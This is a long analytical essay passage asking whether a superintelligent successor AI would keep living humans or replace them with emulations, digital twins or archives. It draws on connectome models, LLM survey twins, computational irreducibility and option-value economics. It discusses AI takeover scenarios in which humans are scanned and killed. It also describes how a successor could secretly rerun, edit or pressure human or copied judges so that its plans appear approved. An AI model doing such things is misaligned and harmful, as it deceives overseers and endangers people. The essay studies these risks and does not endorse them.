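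BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, links brain, body and surroundings better than OpenWorm does. Its 136 detailed neurons steer a simulated body towards a chemical along a realistic zigzag path. Its builders adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so its success does not show that the wiring alone produces the movement. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Based on how quickly the predictions improved with more data, the team estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

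The wiring of the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, has proved surprisingly informative. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole brain that used the same simple equation for every neuron. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, using the fly's feeding circuit. The model's predictions agreed with experiments in 91% of 164 cases, mostly about feeding and grooming. Shiu also co-wrote the emulation report and holds shares in Eon Systems, a company that works on brain emulation.

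Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, extended this approach to the nerve cord, which controls the legs. Their network has 172,433 neurons and keeps Shiu's parameter values without further fitting. They first wrote down what would count as success, then stimulated 15 pathways with known functions. As a control, they shuffled the wiring so that each neuron kept the same number of connections but had different partners. Seven pathways worked in the real wiring, failed in the shuffled version and met the criterion. One of these makes a fly extend its mouthparts in response to sugar.

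Several of the other failures had identifiable causes. The simulated neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not drive its muscle neuron, because an electrical link joins the two in a real fly and the connectome records only chemical synapses. When Minnick and colleagues added the link by hand, the pathway worked. Some steering neurons turn a walking fly by reducing activity on one side of its body, but the network was silent, so they had no activity to reduce. With faint background activity, most of these neurons reduced it, though not always by enough to pass the test. Any odour also activated about 68% of the cells that represent odours, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the team weakened one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

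They then put the network in a simulated body and released it in nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour. On average it reached 95% of them, compared with 18% for the shuffled network. The network supplied a single number for how attractive the odour was, but a rule that the team wrote by hand did the navigating, comparing the odour on the fly's two sides to work out which way to turn. When they replaced that number with a constant in a smaller test, the fly with the shuffled network reached an average of 2.55 of 3 sources, up from 0.1.

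Training part of a model makes it even harder to tell what the wiring contributes. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's connectome into a controller that learns to move a simulated body. Minnick and colleagues mention another experiment in which a worm's connectome controlled a fly's body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly. Similarly, if builders trained an emulation on recordings of a person, it might talk like that person because of that training, even if the brain scan contributed little.

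### Imitating people with language models

Simulations of people are much further along, because they don't require knowledge of the brain. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person would. On a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as the participants themselves at reproducing their answers.

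Most of that 85% reflects what people of the participant's type tend to say, so it is not the share of a person that the model captured. A model given only facts such as the participant's age, sex and politics scored about 71% on the same measure, and the interview added the other 14 percentage points. The models also did well at reproducing group results. In five behavioural experiments, they and the human participants reproduced the same four effects and failed to reproduce the fifth.

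Later studies used questionnaires instead of interviews to build *digital twins*, which are models of particular people. One data set, Twin-2K-500, has more than 500 answers from each person. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins built from it predict answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which people match their own earlier answers. They reproduce about half of the behavioural effects that researchers tested.

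*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) put such twins through a harder test, with 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. It measured accuracy by the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the whole scale, with 1 being a perfect match. Twins with the full personal data averaged 0.748, and twins with only demographic facts averaged 0.746, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers scored 0.629. Hundreds of a person's answers thus barely improved the model's predictions of that person's next answer. The detailed data helped more with ranking people relative to one another, but even then the correlation between twins and humans was only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did.

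Park's interviews added much more than these questionnaires, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different measures. Interviews may have helped more because an interviewer asks follow-up questions and lets people explain themselves. The subject matter also differed. An interview about someone's life covers much of the same ground as a survey of attitudes, while the 19 studies asked about things that the earlier questionnaires had not covered. If this difference explains most of the gap, twins are good at filling in answers close to ones they already have but poor at predicting answers on less familiar subjects.

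### Averages, individuals and new situations

A low average error can hide a complete failure to model individuals. Suppose that most people score between 3 and 4 on a five-point personality scale. A program that answered 3.5 for everyone would be within half a point for most people, without using any information about them. It would be further off only for people with unusually high or low scores. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) checked for this problem when it tested whether models could infer people's personalities from their writing. Many of the models gave estimates close to what would be expected of people in general. GPT-4 showed the best evidence of picking up individual differences, but only to a limited extent.

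A successor interested in populations might not need accurate models of individuals. It could want to know how many people would accept an offer without caring which ones. Simulations are better suited to this than to predicting individuals, but their errors do not simply cancel out. If a thousand people each misremember a date, their mistakes may fall evenly on both sides of it. A thousand digital twins that run on one language model, however, share its tendencies, and adding another thousand would not correct for them. To measure the shared error, a researcher has to put at least some of the questions to real people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* examines when twins hold enough stable information about people to replace part of a human sample.

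Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, was a more ambitious attempt to predict behaviour in general. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes how they further trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data, usually better than models psychologists had designed for the particular experiment. It also did well on some experiments that differed from those in its training.

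Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that predicting people's choices does not show that a model produces them the way people do. In a test of short-term memory, where people typically manage about seven digits, Centaur could recall as many as 256. When told to respond quickly, it gave reaction times of a thousandth of a second, faster than a nerve signal can get from the eye to the hand. In these tests Centaur did well near its training data and failed where the answer depended on a limit of the human brain that the data had not conveyed, as one would expect of a simulation rather than an emulation. More training examples could correct each failure, but someone would first have to notice it.

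Larger or more helpful language models will not necessarily be better at imitating people. *Synthetic Personalities* reports findings from Psych-201, a newer set of experiments, that the extra training that turns a language model into a chat assistant made it behave less like humans in every model family the researchers examined. Asking a chat model to play a particular person did not improve its predictions of individuals. These results concern models that companies had trained to be useful assistants. A successor that wanted accurate imitations could train a model for that purpose alone, as Binz's team did.

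### What a more capable successor could change

We can infer very little about what a successor could do from the present cost of microscopes, proofreading and computing, because it could build more microscopes and write better software. The slow progress on the worm is also weak evidence that emulation is inherently difficult, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation worldwide. Digital twins have been built from a few hundred survey answers or a two-hour interview, whereas a successor could record someone's speech, movements and brain activity for years. It would need such data however intelligent it was, because more than one mind could have produced the same written records. Nobody knows how predictable a person would be from that much data.

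A successor might not have to study everyone this closely. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and applying the results to larger brains, where they can measure only structure. A successor could similarly record a few thousand people in great detail, scan their brains afterwards, and use what it learned to interpret scans of everyone else. It would need living humans to start such a project, but they would be much less useful to it once the project had succeeded.

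A successor would also have to decide when an emulation was good enough, apart from whether it was conscious or the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested ignoring any difference smaller than the brain's own variation from one trial to the next. Park's team applied a similar standard when they judged their models against how consistently people answered when they retook the survey. This is sensible because nobody should expect a copy to be more consistent than the original. But a successor can apply the standard only while the original is alive to take the test, and only to situations the successor has thought to try.

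A careful successor would therefore compare its emulations with living people under as many unusual conditions as it could devise. Suppose it found no important differences and let the last living humans die. If something truly new then came up, it could still ask a million emulations how people would react, and they might all agree. But if it had built them all on the same mistaken assumption about how neurons work, they could all be wrong in the same way.

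## If humans are kept for what they know or judge, must they be alive?

How accurate a simulation has to be depends on what the successor wants to learn from it. In a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post replying to Musk, Scott Alexander argued that a curious AI would soon settle for very little accuracy. He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually ends badly for the flies. An AI might find human flourishing interesting for a time, just as researchers have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, the researchers went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

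Leaving human society intact is also a slow way to study it. Alexander suggested that the AI could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and explore the rest by simulation. Many of the simulations could be crude. The citizens in the computer game SimCity are little more than sets of preferences about traffic, which may be enough for studying traffic. He predicted that the AI would scan all humans, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and run simulations that mostly need little computing power to learn how intelligent life works in general. It would then simulate a trillion other creatures of roughly that kind, lose interest in those too, and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. The accelerator is a joke, but the order of events is a serious argument that curiosity about a subject protects it only until the curious party has learned enough.

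### Systems that have to run

*AI Needs Us?* argues that an AI could never learn enough about humans. One of its reasons is *computational irreducibility*, an idea from the physicist Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science*. Some systems have a formula that gives their state after any number of steps, but others seem to have no such shortcut, and the only way to find out what they will do is to go through almost as many steps as the system itself.

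Wolfram illustrates this with cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. Under the rule he numbers 128, a cell will be black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. A solid black block loses one cell from each end at every step, so we can work out that a block of 1,001 cells will shrink to a single cell after 500 steps without drawing the rows in between. Under rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. This rule is hardly more complicated, but its pattern is so intricate that anyone who wants the millionth row has to work through the rows before it. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) formally defines the idea and proves from that definition that no computation of an irreducible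 system's later state can be faster than simulating the system.

If human society is computationally irreducible, a successor can't use an equation to predict how the next century will go, because something has to go through every step. That could be a simulation rather than living humans. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that a faster computer can still get ahead of an irreducible process by performing every step more quickly. A successor with a good enough emulation of humanity could therefore run through a century in a day.

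For many questions, the successor could skip most of the steps as well. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for coarser descriptions of all 256 of the simplest automata and found one for 240. Rule 146, for example, looks random close up. But if you divide its cells into groups of three and count a group as black only when all three cells are black, the groups follow rule 128 exactly. Someone who only wants to know when the large black areas will disappear can therefore use rule 128, which is easier.

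This is only suggestive. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible, but the only easy description of it that Israeli and Goldenfeld found is the trivial one that a certain pattern of five cells never appears after the start. Human societies also differ from rows of cells. Still, insurers forecast how many of their customers will die next year without knowing which ones, so people too can be predictable in outline even when the details are not.

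The other reason *AI Needs Us?* gives is sensitivity to initial conditions, the subject of chaos theory. The post cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculations about billiard balls. Predicting the ninth collision requires allowing for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th would require accounting for every particle in the universe, because each collision multiplies any error in the ball's direction. If each collision multiplied the error by ten, measuring the first shot to one more decimal place would extend the forecast by only one collision.

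Wolfram distinguishes chaos from irreducibility. In a chaotic system, the forecaster lacks information about the starting point, whereas an irreducible system takes a great deal of computing to forecast even with complete information. Faster computers help only with the second problem, so chaos is the better reason to keep living humans. A simulated humanity would drift away from the real one however good its initial scans were, and the successor would see a possible future rather than the actual one.

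Physics may limit how accurate brain scans can be. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers whether the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which rules out perfect copies of an unknown quantum state, matters for copying brains. If the brain works by neurons that either fire or don't, and smaller events are just noise, the theorem does not matter, because that kind of information can be copied. If a person's choices depend on molecular details, no machine could give reliable probabilities for what that person will do far into the future without taking measurements that would change the person. Aaronson does not claim to know which is true. He adds that being impossible to copy would not protect humans from an AI that did not value this.

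### Pi and calibration

One commenter under *AI Needs Us?* objected that the argument proves too much because it also applies to the digits of pi. An AI can learn more digits only by computing them, so one that wanted to learn as much as possible would also have to build ever larger computers, and it could use the atoms in human bodies. Something is not a priority just because it is unknown. The author replied that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things than pi.

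The post measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure pi is simple, as the author says, because a short program can print its digits forever. But random noise is more complex than pi or people, because no program shorter than the noise itself can reproduce it. Alexander had already pointed out in 2023 that an AI whose curiosity followed this sort of measure might want to replace humans with noise. If humans are worth watching, it must be for some reason other than their complexity.

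Another commenter accepted that an AI would need some real humans, but only to calibrate its simulations. It would use the simulations to predict other AIs it might meet in space, along with the civilisations that built them. Once the simulations worked, it would no longer need the humans. The author doubted that calibration could ever succeed, and a later comment added that even a successful simulation must be checked against the original.

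Verification is needed because copies that nobody checks can all share a mistake, but it does not take eight billion people or require that they live freely. The same comment mentioned that an AI could run thousands of "physical simulations", each with real people living on a real planet under a false sky.

### Facts, patterns and the actual future

Some of what a successor might want to know about humans is fixed, such as how a language worked or who built the first AI systems, so an archive can hold it. Living witnesses can add what nobody recorded, but only while they remember it.

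A successor might instead want general patterns, such as how people behave when food is short. For these it needs a sample. Suppose that a share *p* of all people would react in a certain way, and that the successor estimates *p* from *n* people chosen at random. The typical error of the estimate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If *p* is one half, 2,500 people give an error of one percentage point. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. An error of half a point takes 10,000 people, and a quarter of a point takes 40,000. The formula does not include the size of the whole population, so as long as the population is much larger than the sample, 2,500 people reveal about as much about eight billion people as about one million. Alexander's few thousand humans are therefore a reasonable number for learning about common behaviour.

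*AI Needs Us?* responds to this sort of reasoning by arguing that rare events and unusual individuals sometimes matter most in a complex system. A sample of 2,500 would almost certainly miss a trait found in one person in a million. To have a 95% chance of including at least one person with the trait, a successor would need to study about three million people. That is still less than 0.04% of those now alive, and once the study was finished, the results would be fixed facts that the successor could store.

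Studying more people does not help reveal patterns in whole civilisations, because humanity is a single case however many members it has. Some defenders of preservation have this kind of knowledge in mind. Turchin (2017), in *Message to Any Future AI*, suggests that humans could be useful to an AI inside simulations of its ancestors, which might explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. Miller and Turchin, in *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, likewise imagine an AI cataloguing the kinds of superintelligence that species like ours tend to build. Living humanity would give such an AI only one history to study, while a thousand simulations with slightly different starting points would give it a thousand, and chaos would help by making them diverge. A flaw common to all the simulations could still mislead the AI, but the living population could expose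 that flaw only in the one history it actually had.

Only the living population can show what this particular humanity will do next, because an archive contains nothing later than the day it closed and a simulation drifts away from the original. But the question lasts only as long as the people do. If a successor killed everyone, there would be no future human behavior left to predict. Alexander made a similar point about an AI that wanted to know every fact about the solar system. It might decide to destroy the solar system, since it could then be certain that it knew everything there was to know about it. A successor's inability to predict humans therefore gives it no reason to keep them unless it also wants their future to happen so that it can find out how it goes.

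### Who would want to watch?

A successor that shared the world with humans would need to predict them, since they could get in its way. But it could also remove that need by getting rid of them. Soares and Yudkowsky argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that a superintelligence could learn what it needed to without feeling anything like curiosity, much as chess programs win without feeling dedication. If it learned things only to act on them, it would have little use for the next century of human history unless humans could affect its plans.

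Musk imagines an AI that seeks knowledge for its own sake. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he argued that part of understanding the universe is finding out where humanity will go. He added that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain a tiny number of extra robots, all much the same, and lose the chance to see how humans develop. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, answered that humans might be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into, and that it could make a million different kinds of robot.

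Patel answers the claim that robots are all the same, but he doesn't fully answer the point about what the AI would give up by keeping humans. He himself went on to say that the AI could send its many robots to other stars and leave the humans on Earth. If it gave up almost nothing by doing so, even a faint interest in their future might be enough reason to keep them.

But the AI would have to be interested in these humans in particular. If it merely liked watching events whose outcome it did not know, it could create a new species and watch that. Football supporters would not accept a simulated season with better football in place of their own club's season, because they already care about the club. An AI that insisted on watching the real humanity would likewise have an interest closer to a final goal than to an instrumental reason, and its builders would have had to give it that interest.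 Musk more or less accepts this, since he proposes to make understanding the universe xAI's mission and says the result is a matter of probability.

This kind of interest also wouldn't guarantee decent treatment. Alexander pointed out that an AI might find suffering as interesting as flourishing, and might let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group.

### Humans as a check

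A successor might also value humans for their judgement of things other than themselves. In their letter to an imagined AI that cares only about paperclips, Miller and Turchin argue that even a superintelligence can have blind spots. These could come from chance events in its training, or from subjects its makers steered it away from. A mind with a different history would be better able to notice them. After a stroke, one of the two authors' thinking seemed normal to him, but he asked relatives he trusted to watch for lapses he might miss.

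Their other example is the game of Go. AlphaZero-type programs play it far better than any human, but Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding one or two meaningless stones to the board could make them blunder. This is weaker evidence for keeping humans than it looks, because Lan's team used a program to search for the positions. Humans contributed only by recognising that the resulting moves were bad, which even a beginner could do.

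Some invented figures illustrate how much a human check might help. Suppose a human judge rejects 70% of bad plans and 20% of good ones, and makes mistakes unrelated to the successor's. If the successor is 99% sure that a plan is good and the judge rejects it, the odds that the plan is good fall from 99 to 1 to about 28 to 1. The successor should still be nearly 97% confident, but the chance that the plan is bad has more than tripled, so it would be worth looking again before doing something irreversible.

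None of this requires the judge to be alive. A faithful emulation would have the history that made the original person's judgement different from the AI's, so it should notice the same things. Miller and Turchin can hardly deny this, because they write on the premise that they and everyone else are probably already in a simulation run by the AI they are addressing. The humans whose judgement they offer would then be simulated, and they ask the AI to keep the simulation going. They also ask it to improve human thinking, but an AI that redesigned its critics might give them its own blind spots.

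The owner of a copy can edit it, reset it to the moment before it heard the question, or rerun it until it gives a different answer. Nobody can do these things to a living person. Aaronson noticed something similar when he used AI to write poems. He never wanted to frame one, because he could always refresh the page and get another just as good, so the AI never really committed to any of them. A copied judge's verdict has the same weakness, whereas a living person who says no will remember saying it and may tell others.

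In each run, the same invented judge has an 80% chance of approving a good plan and a 30% chance of approving a bad one, so an approval from a single, honestly reported run favours "good" over "bad" by about 2.7 to 1. Suppose the successor instead makes ten independent runs and reports an approval if it gets at least one. A good plan will almost always get one. A bad plan will get one about 97% of the time, because the probability that all ten runs reject it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The reported approval therefore favours "good" by only 1.03 to 1. Someone who began with no opinion would be 73% confident in the plan after an approval from the single run, but 51% confident after one reported from the ten runs.

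An exact copy of a judge in the same state would presumably give the same answer every time, so the successor would have to vary something, perhaps the wording of the question, to get ten independent runs. If the successor could edit the copy, it could get approval without reruns, and that approval would be worthless.

A successor that honestly wanted to know whether its plan was good would have no reason to do any of this. It could run the copy ten times and count every answer. If eight of the ten approved, the odds that the plan was good would be about 209 to 1, far better than one living judge could offer. That figure is too high for repeated runs of one person, because the same prejudices would affect every run, but the successor could use copies of many different people. It could also ask the same copy a question in two different ways, without the first answer influencing the second.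 For the successor's own purposes, fairly treated copies could well be better judges than living humans.

The loss falls mainly on outsiders who see the verdict but not how the successor obtained it. *Strategic Private Experimentation*, an economics paper by Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), analyses the general case of someone who can run tests in private and hide the failures. Such a person can still persuade a sceptic if the tests are accurate enough and the sceptic demands enough successes, because each test uses resources and a false claim takes more tests to support.

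With the invented judge, each approval takes an average of 1.25 runs if the plan is good and 3.33 if it is bad. Suppose the successor knows whether the plan is good, getting it accepted is worth 100 to the successor, and each run costs 1. If an outsider demands 50 approvals, getting them costs about 63 for a good plan and about 167 for a bad one, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the plan is good. If each run costs a thousandth as much, the outsider has to demand 50,000 approvals to get the same protection. Felgenhauer and Schulte also find that persuasion becomes impossible when the number of results the tester can present is limited and the stakes are high enough. Copies that cost almost nothing to run would make that limit much easier to reach.

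It also matters whether outsiders know how many runs the successor could have made. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that if the maximum number of extra tests is common knowledge, the tester can prove it is hiding nothing by using its leftover tests on uninformative questions and publishing every result. If outsiders are unsure of the maximum, they may suspect a hidden failure, which can leave even an honest tester worse off. A successor made up of several AI systems could have this problem internally if one system had to rely on verdicts that another had collected.

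Living humans help here because their number is known and nobody can reset them. But a successor with power over them could question them in secret, threaten them or choose whom to quote. Miller and Turchin assure their AI that humans would honour its trust because human existence depends on its favour, but that dependence also gives humans a reason to tell it what it wants to hear. An outsider needs a judge that the successor cannot secretly rerun or pressure, and a copy of a person running on the outsider's own computers could serve better than a living person under the successor's control.

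## If humans are kept in case they are needed later, is an archive enough?

A successor that could think of no use for humans might still keep them, in case it thought of one later. This argument is convenient for defenders of preservation because they do not have to say what the use would be. But it only gives the successor a reason to make sure it could still use humans later, and a good enough archive might do that too.

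### Where option value comes from

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open while one may still learn something relevant to it. The idea comes from economists studying when to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that people who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average will make irreversible changes too readily when they could wait and learn more.

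Suppose that a landowner can clear a forest for farming. The farm would earn 50 in this period and 50 in the next, or 100 in total. The standing forest is worth 10 in this period. In the next there is a 30% chance that it will prove to contain something valuable and be worth 200, and otherwise it will be worth 10 again. Its average value in the next period is 67, so a forest kept for good is worth 77, and clearing it looks better. But the landowner could also wait one period, see what the forest contains, and clear it only if it contains nothing special. That plan is worth

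10 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 50 = 105

which beats clearing the forest now. The chance to learn raises the value of leaving it alone for the moment from 77 to 105, and the difference of 28 is the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that this has nothing to do with disliking risk. A landowner who cares only about averages should still wait, but only because waiting brings information.

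The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, lists three conditions that must all hold for delay to be of value: uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn. If nothing more can be learned, there is no gain from waiting. The chapter adds that irreversibility is a matter of degree. A cleared forest may grow back with different plants, and the chapter accepts that people may one day recreate extinct species. The easier a loss is to undo, the less it is worth paying to avoid it.

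Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give an example of a value that people discovered late. Botanists had recently found a wild relative of maize on remote Mexican land that was due for development. Unlike ordinary maize, it grows back each year without being sown. Successfully crossing it with ordinary maize might save American farmers $150 a hectare on 28 million hectares, or about $4 billion a year. Fisher and Krutilla called the figure highly conjectural, and farmers still sow maize every year.

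A plant breeder wants the wild grass for its genes, and a packet of seed in a freezer would keep those without any need to protect the mountain. But somebody had to find the grass before its seed could be frozen, and leaving the land alone also kept whatever else was growing there unnoticed. An archive of humanity would have the same weakness as the seed packet, because it would contain only what the successor had thought to collect. Whole preserved bodies and brains would reduce the problem, since they include many things that nobody chose to record, but they would not include anything that exists only between people, such as a working orchestra.

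### Reversible killing

In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published an open letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity. Chakrabarti (2025) updated it. The first argument in both versions is option value. An AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, and it might discover a reason to want humans around.

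Both versions concede that the AI might be able to bring humans back, but argue that this would probably take a lot of resources, perhaps more than leaving people alive, and that revived humans would be less inclined to trust it. If the AI is determined to go ahead, the letter asks it at least to make sure first that it can reverse what it does. Chakrabarti extends the request to all life on Earth. A biosphere would be much harder to rebuild than a human population, but keeping it would take up a planet. Neither version estimates the resources involved, though the argument depends on them.

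Turchin argues that sparing humans and killing them are asymmetric choices, because an AI that spares them can still kill them later but can't undo killing them. Yet a section near the end of his message to future AIs is headed "Kill us in a reversible way". If an AI must get rid of humanity, he asks it to freeze people's brains, or at least to scan them and keep the information almost forever. He also asks it to wait as long as possible ("Don't rush to kill humans!"), because it may later find many uses for humans, and rebuilding them will probably take a smaller share of its resources by then. His request is sensible, but an AI that could grant it would no longer face the asymmetry, because it could rebuild humanity after killing it.

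### When the archive would do

Whether a successor should keep living humans therefore depends on how well the archive works and how much it saves. Let *p* be the chance that the successor will need humans, and *V* what they would be worth to it if it did. Keeping living humans costs *c* over the whole wait, and making and keeping an archive costs *a*. If the need arises, a successor with only an archive pays *K* to attempt a revival, which works with probability *q*. On average, then, living humans are worth

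*pV* − *c*

and the archive is worth

*p*(*qV* − *K*) − *a*

Living humans are the better choice when the first exceeds the second, which simplifies to

*p*[(1 − *q*)*V* + *K*] > *c* − *a*

The right-hand side is the extra upkeep of living people. The left-hand side is the expected price of having only the archive: the value lost if revival fails, plus the cost of trying, multiplied by the chance that any of this matters. (If *K* is greater than *qV*, revival is not worth attempting, and the condition becomes *pV* > *c* − *a*.)

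Suppose keeping humans alive costs 100 and keeping the archive costs 1, so the extra upkeep for living humans is 99. There is a 1% chance that the successor will need humans, who would then be worth 100,000 to it, and a revival costs 1,000. If revival works half the time, the expected loss from relying on the archive is 0.01 × (50,000 + 1,000), or 510. That is more than 99, so the successor should keep people alive. If revival works 99% of the time, the expected loss is 0.01 × (1,000 + 1,000), or 20, and the archive is enough. With these figures, the archive is enough once revival works more than about 91% of the time.

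Nobody knows the value of *q*, since no one has yet read a memory from a preserved brain, let alone revived its owner. It would also depend on what the successor needed. Frozen embryos might be enough if it needed human bodies, but they would be useless if it needed the judgement of people who remembered the twenty-first century.

The archive also has to exist before it can replace anybody. At current prices, mapping one human brain would cost trillions of dollars, so *a* could be larger than *c* for a successor that had only just taken power. It would then do better to keep people alive while it learned to scan them. But Turchin thinks this early period is the most dangerous one, because a young AI has few resources and may want the nearest materials, and because humans might still be able to switch it off.

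### How long the doubt would last

One reader answered the 2023 letter in the role of an AI that wants only to make squiggles. This AI would probably keep humans in some form while it was unsure whether they could help, because keeping them would take comparatively few resources. But its first priority would be to work out the best strategy, and it expected to finish. After that, humans would survive only if they really were useful for making squiggles.

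The same invented figures show how quickly this might happen. Suppose the successor sees a 1% chance that humans have some use it has not found. If the use exists, each year of research has a 10% chance of finding it. Living humans cost 10 a year more than the archive. Revival works half the time, so a successor left with only the archive when the use turned up would lose 51,000 on average. In the first year, the chance of finding a use is one in a thousand, so another year of living humans is worth 51, well above the extra 10 it costs. But each year without a discovery makes it less likely that a use exists. After sixteen such years, another year of living humans is worth about 9.5, which is less than the extra cost, so the successor should switch to the archive.

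This applies only to questions that research can settle. A successor might also need humans because of an event it could not have predicted by thinking, such as a fault in its own machinery. If the chance of such an event stays at one in a thousand every year, another year of living humans is still worth 51 after a million years. Option value is therefore a weak long-term protection if humans are kept in the hope that the successor will discover what they are for. It is stronger if they are kept as a precaution against accidents.

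*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delaying an action often reduces its benefits and may mean missing the best moment for it. A successor would have to count these drawbacks against keeping people alive.

### What living people would cost

Turchin has estimated how much material each option would take. Storing information about humans would take only a few milligrams of advanced computing material, which he thinks could hold exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). A small group of living people would need a space base of several thousand tons or less. He allows ten tons per person, so a space habitat for everyone would weigh around 100 billion tons. Leaving people where they are would take by far the most material, because the Earth weighs 6 × 10²¹ tons, or 60 billion times as much as the habitat.

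A few milligrams of material could store everyone's genome, but everyone's brain scan would need more. At 2 petabytes each, the wiring maps of eight billion people come to 16 million exabytes. If a milligram holds one exabyte, storing them takes 16 kilograms, which is still several trillion times lighter than the habitat.

Humans also need only a tiny share of the Sun's energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. That share is a minimum, because growing food takes far more energy than the food contains, and people want more than food. If everyone used about 10 kilowatts, as the average American does for all purposes, the share would rise to 2 × 10⁻¹³. Leaving the Earth all its sunlight would take about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion, which is over 200,000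 times as much energy as human bodies use.

All these shares are tiny, but Soares and Yudkowsky argue in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* that this would not be enough for a successor to keep humans, since there are many negligible expenses and nobody takes one on without a reason. You could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't. Likewise, an AI would use 800 gigawatts on humans only if it cared more about the result, or its consequences, than about anything else it could do with that power.

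This is a good reply to anyone who argues only that keeping humans takes few resources. It is less effective against option value, which gives the AI a consequence to care about. Suppose a successor would lose the equivalent of a millionth of the Sun's output if it needed humans and had none. Suppose also that revival works nine times in ten, and that revival and the archive use negligible resources. Spending the energy for eight billion bodies is then worthwhile if the chance of needing humans is above about one in 50 million, while spending the Earth's full daylight is worthwhile only if the chance is above about one in 220.

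A chance of one in 50 million is easy to imagine, but so is an equally small chance that living humans would seriously harm the successor, perhaps by building a rival to it. Turchin replies that the successor could make this risk as low as it liked, and could still kill humans later if it had to. But guarding people takes effort, and people in storage cannot build anything, so any risk from living humans is a reason to prefer the archive.

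He also argues that humans become safer as the successor grows, because an AI that has settled half the galaxy has little use for the atoms of one planet. The reply about negligible expenses applies here too. Earth would be a smaller part of what such an AI owned, but that would not make its material less useful, and a more capable AI might even be able to do more with it.

To spare the Earth, a successor that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for sunlight that followed the Earth around its orbit. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that heat from the collectors would also cook the planet unless the successor aimed it elsewhere. The successor would expand into space more slowly if it didn't use the Earth's oceans and rock at the start. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies it could have reached would meanwhile pass out of range for good. The OECD chapter describes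 a similar problem in climate policy. Waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending, but warming continues in the meantime and may also be irreversible.

### When the keeper fails

In March 2018 a storage tank at a fertility clinic near Cleveland, Ohio, warmed up over a weekend, and patients lost more than 4,000 eggs and embryos. The alarm meant to alert the staff was off. A frozen archive of humanity would also depend on its keeper. Data written in quartz would survive a power cut, but somebody would still have to read it and have the equipment to turn it into people.

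One reason for keeping humans is that they might put things right if the successor's own machines failed. The successor would then have to revive humans just when the machines meant to do it had broken down. So the *q* in the formula has to be the chance that revival works *when humans are needed*, which could be much lower than the success rate in tests.

In the second case above, revival worked 99% of the time and the archive was enough. Suppose instead that revival works 99% of the time only when the successor is in good order, and 10% of the time when it is badly damaged. If it is badly damaged in half of the situations in which it needs humans, the true *q* is the average of the two rates, 54.5%. The left-hand side of the condition then rises from 20 to 465, which exceeds the extra upkeep of 99, so living humans are the better choice again.

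Living humans would have this advantage only if they could survive without the successor. People in a space base that it built and ran would lose their air when it lost power, perhaps before anyone noticed a problem. Farmers on Earth would still have air, so they would be a much more useful safeguard. But to keep them, the successor would have to leave the planet habitable, which would require it to give up more than any other item in Turchin's comparison.

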